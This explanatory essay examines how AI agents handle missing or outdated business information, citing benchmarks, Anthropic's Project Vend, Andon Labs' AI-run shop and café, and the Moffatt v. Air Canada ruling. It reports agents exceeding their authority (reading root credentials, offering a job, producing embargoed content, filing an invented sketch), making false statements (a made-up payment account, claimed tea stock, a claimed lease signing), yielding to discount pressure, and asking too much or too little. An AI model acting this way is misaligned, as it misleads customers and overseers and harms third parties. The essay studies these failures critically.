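The stock record that misled the wholesaler's agent would have been good enough for many other orders. It shows 520 bearings on the shelf but omits that 200 are reserved for another customer, which leaves 320 free. The omission matters only for orders of 321 to 520. The agent could safely have promised 50 bearings, and it would have been right to say that the shelf held too few for an order of 600.

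### When information is sufficient

Reference information is sufficient for a task if correcting any error or filling any gap in it would not change what the agent should do. The same record can therefore be sufficient for one order but not for the next.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, put a number on this idea. They test agents that plan routes, shifts and similar work from incomplete records. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. For each hidden fact *h*, they calculate the regret of not knowing it:

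regret(*h*) = min over all plans *x* of max{loss of *x* without *h*, loss of *x* with *h*}

The regret of a hidden fact *h* is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the planner does not know whether *h* holds. It is zero if the same plan is best either way. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged. If the agent knows the other hidden facts, this price has zero regret, so asking about it would not improve the plan. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe and has a regret of 0.093.

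The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to an agent that has only the records, but it matters to one that also knows the other hidden facts. Checking missing facts one at a time can therefore overlook some that matter.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition for questions answered from documents. Context is sufficient if and only if it supports some plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because Texas also has a Paris. The context becomes sufficient if the document adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

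Software can apply this definition without knowing the true answer, but a document with a wrong answer still counts as sufficient. An automatic check of this kind can therefore catch a missing page but not an outdated one, such as the wholesaler's delivery page that still lists the cancelled Thursday van.

### Kinds of gap

Gaps differ in how easily an agent could notice them.

| Kind of gap | Example at the wholesaler | Could the agent detect it? |
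|---|---|---|
| Never written down | The warehouse packs nothing after noon on Fridays, which only the staff know | Not from the records; it could only suspect such a rule and ask |
| Out of date | The delivery page still lists the van cancelled in June | Only if the page has a date or something newer contradicts it |
| Contradictory | Two delivery pages give different cut-off times | Yes, if it retrieves both |
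| Present but not retrieved | The reservations are in the order book, which the agent did not open | Sometimes; it could notice that the stock record has no column for reservations |
| Ambiguous in the request | A customer orders "the usual bearings" but has bought two sizes | Yes, by checking past orders |

An agent may act even when it could detect that information is missing. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent passes only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The 17 models tested included releases up to spring 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%.

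Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%. In one such task, a file's own data dates a policy draft to 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. Agents did much better, at 67%, when they lacked a tool that the task required. In some tasks, the problem became apparent only after work had begun. When agents failed to stop on these tasks, a tool had already given them the information that revealed the problem in 74% of cases.

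That figure includes both agents that overlooked the problem and agents that noticed it and continued. In one case of the second kind, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

### Acting, looking up, asking and abstaining

An agent facing a gap can act on its best guess, look the fact up, ask a person or abstain. The scoring from the previous section extends easily to these options. A right action gains 1, a wrong one loses *L*, and abstaining earns 0. Suppose that asking costs *c*, which covers the person's time and the customer's wait, and always yields the right answer. Asking is then worth 1 − *c*. Acting with a probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), so acting beats asking only if

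*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 1 − *c*, which simplifies to *p* > 1 − *c*/(1 + *L*)

Suppose the wholesaler earns $10 from a promise it keeps, loses $90 on one it breaks, and spends $2 to get an answer from a salesperson. Then *L* is 9, *c* is 0.2, and the threshold is 1 − 0.2/10 = 0.98. The agent should promise without asking only if it expects to be wrong less than once in 50 promises.

| Chance of being right, *p* | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best choice |
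|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$10 | $8 | Ask |
| 95% | $5 | $8 | Ask |
| 98% | $8 | $8 | Either |
| 99% | $9 | $8 | Act |

At 95%, which is above the 90% threshold for abstaining, acting is better than abstaining, but asking is better still. An agent that compares only acting and abstaining would miss the best option. If asking loses as much as a right action gains (*c* = 1), the two thresholds are the same and asking has no advantage over abstaining.

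Looking something up is often cheaper than asking, but it can fail. Suppose a search costs *s* and finds the fact with probability *q*, and the agent asks a person if the search finds nothing. Searching first is then worth 1 − *s* − (1 − *q*)*c*, which is better than asking straight away if *q* is above *s*/*c*. If a search costs the wholesaler 10 cents, *s* is 0.01, and the agent should search first whenever the search has more than a 5% chance of finding the fact.

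Each failed search makes it less likely that the fact is in the files at all. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this for a manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Let *r* be the probability that the fact is in the records, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *rα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

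With *r* at 0.5 and *α* at 0.8, the chances are 40% for the first search, 13% for the second and 3% for the third. With a cut-off of 5%, the wholesaler's agent should search twice and then ask. Wang and colleagues show that when replies are delayed, an agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits.

People don't always give the right answer, either. If a person is right with probability *a*, the threshold for acting becomes *a* − *c*/(1 + *L*). For a salesperson who is right 97% of the time, it falls from 98% to 95%. Replies can also be incomplete. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the coworker who knows the missing facts. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, they rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it.

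The hardest quantity to obtain is *p*. Models already answered too often when the stated threshold was 75% or 90%, so they are unlikely to follow a 98% threshold reliably. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that agents failed to weigh the cost of gathering information correctly even in simple settings, but did better when the method made the uncertainties and costs explicit. A wholesaler that cannot estimate these uncertainties and costs could instead list the facts, such as reservations, that its agent must check before every promise.

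### How often agents ask

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents ask when a task is incomplete. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and reporting on access logs, and includes seven versions of each. One version is complete, and the other six leave out or make vague the goal (what to produce), the context (which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do).

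The test ran five models three times on every version in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. The two OpenAI models were a generation old when the paper appeared, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra.

A run counts as a success if the agent finishes the task and breaks none of its rules, including rules that the incomplete version leaves out. The table gives shares of the 2,880 runs in each condition.

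| What the task lacked | Success | Agent asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – | – |
| Clear goal | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Any stated goal | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Clear constraints | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Any stated constraints | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

On average, agents asked questions in only about 14% of the runs with missing information. Nobody answered these questions, so the last column is an estimate. When an agent asked, Huang and colleagues replaced the run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This assumes that the answer supplies everything missing and that the agent uses it as well as if it had been there from the start. The estimate covers only the questions that agents did ask, so it does not show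 what an agent that asked more often could achieve.

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, and those questions would have helped the most. When constraints were missing, they hardly ever asked about them. They finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. For example, in a task to create a storage bucket, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness finished all three runs both with and without the stated restrictions. Without them, it also read the account profile and a packet of root credentials each time.

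The zero in the table is a harsh score, because nobody had told the agents about the rules. Still, a careful employee might ask before opening root credentials. Similarly, a sales agent with no discount limit in its instructions could sell at a price no manager would have approved, and the order would look complete.

How often agents asked depended on the harness as well as the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete information in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. A company that switches harnesses may therefore find that its agent asks much more or much less often, even with the same model.

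### What agents gain from answers

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask questions about missing information. They removed one or two pieces of information from long tasks to create 285 incomplete versions. A language model that knew the missing details played the user and answered only questions about them. The agents ran on five models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, two Claude models (Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) and two Gemini models (3 Pro and 3 Flash).

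In the 100 versions based on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 100% of the complete tasks, 47% of the incomplete ones, and 78% of the incomplete ones when it could ask. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 100%, 42% and 74%. A task counted as a success if any of three attempts succeeded, which is too lenient a standard for a business.

Pu and colleagues chose tasks that three of the models could already do, and in trials, agents had failed every time on half of the incomplete versions. The drop from 100% is therefore partly due to how the tasks were selected. The recovery is more informative because it shows that agents can use an answer once they have it, although they did not recover fully.

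Answers helped much less on 85 versions of office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, with gains of 4 to 7 percentage points. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question and gained nothing.

How often a model asks also varies from test to test. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of the same models on incomplete TheAgentCompany tasks, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In LHAW's office tasks, the rates were 87%, 79% and 32%, respectively. The two tests used different selections of tasks, so a published rate is a poor guide to how often a model will ask in a company's own system.

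When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively. By then an agent may already have made commitments based on a guess.

### Asking too much

An agent that always asks also costs money. If the wholesaler's agent is 99% sure of each promise, asking every time costs $2,000 per 1,000 promises. Asking prevents about ten broken promises, each of which would turn a $10 gain into a $90 loss. That saves about $1,000, leaving the wholesaler about $1,000 worse off.

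In LHAW's tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 73%. Opus 4.5 gained almost as much from the answers, 31 points compared with 32 for GPT-5.2. Across all of LHAW's tests, a language model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions.

Instructions can change how often an agent asks for missing information. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions over 300 attempts in the first case and 124 in the second. The average share of each task completed rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the executive. The gain was about one and a half times as large with more than twice as many questions, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive the interruptions are.

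Getting an agent to ask only when it should is harder. In *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build a predictive model from a table of data. The researchers renamed the column to be predicted "val_1" or "val_2", added a decoy column under the other name, and asked for a prediction of "value". Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column on 39% to 63% of 51 tasks and never mentioned the ambiguity.

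The error rate is unsurprising, since a random choice between two options would be wrong half the time. The agent's silence about the choice is a bigger problem, because the result looks finished and the customer has no reason to check it. Letting agents ask a well-informed helper one question recovered much of the lost performance. But when prompts encouraged questions, agents also asked them on clear tasks, and discouraging questions led agents to guess on ambiguous ones. Stoisser and colleagues found no combination of model and prompt that avoided both problems.

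Liu and colleagues' results on AgentAbstain show the same trade-off between models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same overall score, but Opus 4.7 handled 79.0% of the tasks that called for stopping and 76.5% of those that called for action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 65.4% and 90.5%. Some of the failures to act may reflect a lack of skill rather than caution. Even so, a business has reason to prefer Opus 4.7's profile if its mistakes are expensive, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's if they are not.

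Questions also cause more delay when several agents rely on the same person. If ten agents wait for the same salesperson, each question delays the other nine. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule applied to each agent's task separately can always produce the best decision. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, it cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the company knows how likely a search is to succeed, which few companies know.

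### Answering from documents

Many business agents mainly answer questions from documents retrieved by a search, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Joren and colleagues studied this method with Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Gemma 27B. These models are all at least two years old, so the study's rates are weak evidence about current models, but its design separates two causes of error that companies often confuse.

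In one study, Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the documents supplied with about 1,450 questions from three public tests as sufficient or insufficient to answer each question. The labels agreed with human judgments in 93% of 115 trial cases. The models tested gave more right answers when the documents were sufficient. But when they failed to answer correctly from sufficient documents, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and better retrieval alone would not have prevented those errors.

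Supplying documents also made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since documents let a model answer more questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any extra material may raise a model's confidence, whether or not it contains the answer.

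Blocking every answer when the documents are insufficient would also block right answers, because the models got 35% to 62% of such questions right, mostly from what they had learned in training. Some questions also had only two possible answers, so a guess could easily be right. Combining the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence worked better, and increased by 2% to 10% the share of given answers that were right. For a wholesaler's private prices, a strict block would stop far fewer right answers, since the model could not have learned those prices in training.

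Agents also misstate documents that contain the information they need. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from a broad overview to points in particular court cases. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The hallucination rate was 13% for NotebookLM, which cites its sources, and 40% for each of the others.

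Most of the hallucinations were unsupported interpretations. The tools described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated that, or stated one senator's opinion as fact. At the wholesaler, a note that a salesperson "thinks the supplier can deliver by Friday" could become "the supplier will deliver by Friday", an error that a search for invented names and numbers would miss.

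The study is small and covers one topic. One person judged all the responses, and the tools date from July and August 2025. Hagar and colleagues describe the results as directional, so the 30% overall rate should not serve as an estimate for business agents.

### Bad documents or bad models

Companies that sell customer-service agents often attribute hallucinations to their customers' documents. My AskAI's *What are AI hallucinations?* (2026) claims that most reported hallucinations in working support systems occur when the agent accurately repeats an outdated page, such as a help page that still lists a 30-day return period after the company has cut it to 14 days.

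The claim is plausible. Parloa's *What are AI hallucinations in customer service?* (2026) cites a Gartner finding that 61% of service organizations have a backlog of articles to edit, and more than a third have no formal process for revising outdated ones. But My AskAI bases the claim on its own experience and gives no counts. It reports that one customer's agent went from resolving 35% of queries to 68% after staff corrected old pages and added missing answers, without changing the model. This shows that better documents help, but a resolution rate does not measure how many false statements came from bad documents.

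An agent that repeats an outdated page makes an error but does not hallucinate. If the page is missing, however, the agent has nothing to repeat. Parloa obscures this difference by listing missing and outdated knowledge as a single cause. My AskAI says more clearly that an agent should decline when no page covers the question, and that an invented answer is a hallucination. It also warns that some vendors blame wrong answers on the customer's documents and then exclude those answers from their hallucination rates.

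The planning test by Tang and colleagues, from November 2026, comes closest to testing whether the documents cause the errors. In 43 tasks, the records lacked facts that a simulated colleague knew. These facts were unwritten rules, recent events or mistakes in the records. The researchers told the agents to ask before planning because their first plan would be carried out. They then repeated the tasks with all the facts supplied.

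| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Average loss, facts missing | Average loss, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the agents had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. This partly supports the vendors, because complete records would have prevented most of the failures. The agents could also have prevented many of them by asking the colleague, but they often asked about the wrong things. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the plan and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not.

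Asking more questions did not solve this problem. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. To do better, it would have had to work out which missing facts could disrupt its plan before deciding what to ask.

The test is stricter than many workplaces because the colleague answers only questions about a specific thing. Asking "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher might mention a broken truck unprompted. But the gap persisted when people played the colleague under the same rule. On 22 of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan could not work in 33% of sessions, versus 6% when it had all the facts at the start.

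Better documents also have limits. A help page won't be updated in time to show that a truck broke down this morning. And in AgentAbstain's tasks with conflicting evidence, the agents had access to both sides, so they could have stopped or asked.

The vendors' argument is strongest for an undated page that looks current, because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. It is much weaker for contradictory pages and ambiguous requests, and it does not apply when an agent misstates a correct document. To find out which kind of error is most common in its system, a company could compare the false statements in a sample of complaints with the documents the agent retrieved. If a false statement appears in a document, someone needs to correct the document. If it appears in none of them, the agent added it, and correcting the documents may not stop the agent from doing so again.

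## How a gap becomes a wrong commitment

A gap in the records does no harm while the agent is only reading them. When the wholesaler's agent saw 520 bearings listed in the stock record, it could still have checked the order book or asked a salesperson. The gap became harmful when the agent wrote to a customer, "Yes, we can deliver 400 units by Friday," because the customer would plan around that answer.

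### From gap to cost

The bearings order went wrong in five steps, and the wholesaler could have stopped it at any of them.

| Step | At the wholesaler | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The stock record omits reservations | A record that shows free stock as well as shelf stock |
| Unstated assumption | The agent treats every unit on the shelf as free to sell | A rule that the agent must check the order book before any promise |
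| Confident statement | "Yes, we can deliver 400 units by Friday" | Wording that states the condition, such as "if none are reserved" |
| Reliance or tool action | The customer books a repair crew for Friday, and the agent books a van | A person's approval before the email or booking goes out |
| Cost | The order is 80 bearings short, and the crew waits | A correction while the customer can still buy elsewhere |

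Fixing the record is the most lasting remedy because it also protects every later order, but somebody has to know about the gap first. The assumption is the hardest step to spot because the agent never writes "I assume that nothing is reserved", and a manager who reads the email sees an ordinary promise. Requiring the agent to list the facts a promise depends on might expose some assumptions, but not those the model fails to recognize.

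Stating the condition is honest, but it leaves the customer to resolve the problem, and the customer knows even less about the reservations than the agent does. If the agent adds the same caution to every email, customers will soon ignore it.

Timing matters most at the fourth step. A promise does little harm until the customer acts on it, so a correction on Wednesday morning might save the repair. A tool action can take effect at once, so if the agent orders goods that the supplier cuts to size, a correction an hour later may be too late.

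### Policies, promises and unauthorized actions

Suppose a customer returns a faulty part and the agent writes, "Our policy is a full refund, and you'll have it by Monday." The first half describes a policy the company has already set, so the agent can look it up and a reviewer can check the statement against the policy page.

The second half is a promise about the future, which no page can confirm. The money will arrive by Monday only if someone starts the refund and the accounts department and the bank process it in time. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* mentions an earlier vending experiment in which an agent promised customers refunds and never issued them. A company can reduce such failures by letting the agent promise a refund only after the payment system has accepted it.

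The agent may also have no authority to grant refunds. Even if it described the policy correctly and the money arrived on time, it would still have done something the company never allowed. More accurate documents would not prevent this unless they also stated the limit on the agent's authority. A limit in the payment software works better because it holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions.

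### Low prices in Anthropic's office shop

In 2025, Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

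Employees ordered tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices for them without finding out what they cost. The shop took its steepest loss when it bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius's delivery estimates were also too optimistic.

Claudius didn't have the costs in front of it, but it could have looked them up with its search tool, so missing information alone doesn't explain why it guessed. Anthropic points to Claudius's eagerness to respond to customers as the reason it didn't search.

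For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Missing information is the most likely cause, because the part of its instructions that Anthropic published contains no payment account, and no customer gained anything from a false one.

Customer pressure and a model that gives in easily explain the discounts better than missing information does. Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days, even though by then it had all the information it needed. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

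Eagerness to please does not explain all of Claudius's mistakes. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. An agent acting only to please would have ordered it immediately, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It seems to have had poor business judgment in general, which sometimes benefited customers but in cases like this benefited no one.

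### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports much better results in the second phase. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also check prices and delivery times in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.

Anthropic then changed the prompt to require Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

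The cost records gave Claudius information it had lacked, and the compulsory checks stopped it from guessing at other missing information. Anthropic counts the checks among its most effective changes. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and prompts all changed within a few months, and the employees who were Claudius's customers also grew tired of pressing for deals.

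Anthropic gave Claudius a supervisor, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests, but the change worked badly. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite Cash.

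Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they had many of the same weaknesses. Meta's HUMBR uses four different models to avoid shared weaknesses. A supervisor built on the same model as the agent it oversees could still enforce a simple rule, such as a minimum price, but ordinary software could do that more cheaply and without exceptions.

### The onion contract

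An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Cash praised the idea and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The customer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was below, the customer would pay the shop.

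The shop could have lost much more than $260. It would have owed $260 at $1.30 a pound and $520 at $1.95, and the terms set no upper limit. The contract would also have been illegal, because the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans this kind of deal in the United States. Neither agent noticed. Another employee happened to know the law and told them, and Cash canceled the plan.

Eagerness best fits the episode, since Cash was already looking for other products to sell in the same way. Missing information was not the main cause. The shop's records contained nothing about onion law, but both agents could search the web or ask a person whether a new kind of contract was allowed. There was also little pressure on them, because the engineer only asked a question.

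Claudius also exceeded its authority on its own. After an employee reported thefts from the refrigerator, it offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. It had no power to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. When a colleague pointed this out, Claudius answered that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway, but it had already made the offer. Requiring a supervisor to approve the final hire doesn't prevent an agent from making an offer that someone could rely on.

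Journalists later tested the agents under more pressure. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes how reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded a version of Claudius to cut all its prices to zero and give away a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Claudius started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80, but the order limit did not prevent it from lowering prices. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

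Andon Labs' Vendo, a newer vending agent, resisted at least one trick when about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested it in 2026. One journalist forged a letter on hotel stationery to make a request look official. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused the request, along with others for firearms and marijuana. These refusals are encouraging, but an obviously improper request is easier to refuse than a friendly request for 10% off.

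### Tea at Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the goods, set the prices and hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Customers pick up a corded phone, tell Luna what they are buying and pay on an iPad.

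Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it didn't. This hallucination about current stock probably cost the shop nothing, but a customer who crossed the city for tea would have wasted the trip, and a wholesale buyer who relied on a similar answer could lose much more.

Luna used two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the written work, while Google's Gemini Flash-Lite handled speech because it was faster and cheaper. PYMNTS notes that the voice model was also more prone to confusion. This is the best explanation for the tea claim, although no published test confirms it. Luna had chosen the stock itself, so the information existed somewhere in the system, but the voice model may not have had the stock list when it answered. Andon Labs could test this by giving both models the same list and asking each whether the shop sells tea. If only the voice model answered yes, the company would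 need a better voice model. If both answered correctly, the voice model probably didn't have the list during the call.

Customer pressure is an unlikely cause, because Luna often withstood it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a visitor who tried and failed to bargain over a $75 hoodie. Luna gave another customer a free sweatshirt in return for a YouTube video about the shop, but it refused when a reporter tried the same approach to get a candle. Giving away a sweatshirt for publicity can also be sensible business.

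Luna also claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary. The claim would not harm a visitor who believed it, but a supplier who believed Luna could sign legal documents for the company might accept an agreement that nobody had authorized.

### Eggs at the Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, staffed by human baristas and run by an agent named Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. The company told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the operational details itself, but to ask for any new tools it needed. Mona arranged permits, electricity and deliveries, and hired the staff.

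In the first week of stocking, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes this account from Andon Labs. The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see purchases such as 6,000 napkins and nine liters of coconut milk.

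Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' staff, attributes the ordering problems to Mona's limited context: once old orders drop out of it, Mona can no longer take them into account. That could explain why Mona sometimes bought far too much bread. It doesn't explain the eggs, because the lack of a stove is not information from an old order. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports a lapse similar to the one Petersson describes at Andon Market, where Luna lost track of its own attendance policy.

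The egg order looks more like a case of missing information and an unchecked assumption. Mona knew about the oven but apparently assumed that a café could cook eggs in the usual way. A short message to a barista would have been enough to check this. No customer had asked for eggs, and the order was written, so no voice model was involved. Mona's instruction to work out the details on its own may have discouraged questions, although agents seldom ask even without such an instruction.

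Some bad orders came from faulty reasoning rather than missing information. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones, which didn't suit the fresh sandwiches on the café's menu.

Mona's application for outdoor seating shows each step from missing information to a wrong commitment. The police asked for a sketch of the site. Mona had never seen the street, but it drew and submitted a sketch anyway, and the police sent it back for revision. Mona could file the application alone because the police website did not require BankID, an electronic identity that Swedes use to sign in to many services. A BankID check is meant to establish who is applying, but it would also have involved a person who could see the street.

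Much of the harm fell on people outside the experiment. A police employee had to examine the invented sketch, and Mona sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel orders. Willison considers this unethical because these people never agreed to take part. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the harm its agent's errors cause.

The café had taken in more than $5,700 by early May. Less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. It was still unprofitable in November. Most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. With so few customers, the café would probably have struggled even without Mona's egg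 purchases.

### When a statement binds the business

Whether the wholesaler must pay for its agent's mistake depends partly on whether the mistake created a contract. Suppose the list price of a bearing is $9.00, but the agent offers 400 of them at $7.40 and the customer accepts. In common-law countries such as the United States and Canada, the customer can usually demand either the goods at that price or the $640 they would have saved. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. A customer who knew the price was a mistake generally cannot enforce the contract.

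A business can also be liable for a misleading statement that never became part of a contract. The customer has to show that the business was careless, that it was reasonable to rely on the statement, and that relying on it caused a loss. Suppose the customer turns down another supplier's offer of $8.00 because of the $7.40 quote. By the time the wholesaler corrects the quote, the other offer has expired and the customer has to pay $9.00. The loss is $1.00 a bearing, or $400. If the wholesaler had corrected the quote before the customer turned down the other offer, there would have been no loss.

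The best-known decision about a chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is of this second kind. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

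In fact, Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that explained this. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused to pay.

The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the chatbot was just part of the website. Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was available on another page. Rivers wrote that the airline had not explained why customers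 should have to check one part of its website against another.

Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, all in Canadian dollars, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. (The decision's own figures actually give $670.88, but two addition errors of $10 each lowered the award.)

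Rivers did not hold that the chatbot's answer had become a term of the contract, or decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document that contains its conditions, but never submitted the relevant part. A company that submitted a clear term might do better.

The decision also does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the refund policy fabricated, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it may have repeated an answer written by an employee. Whether it did made no difference to Moffatt's claim, because Rivers treated a chatbot and a fixed page alike. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, therefore describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

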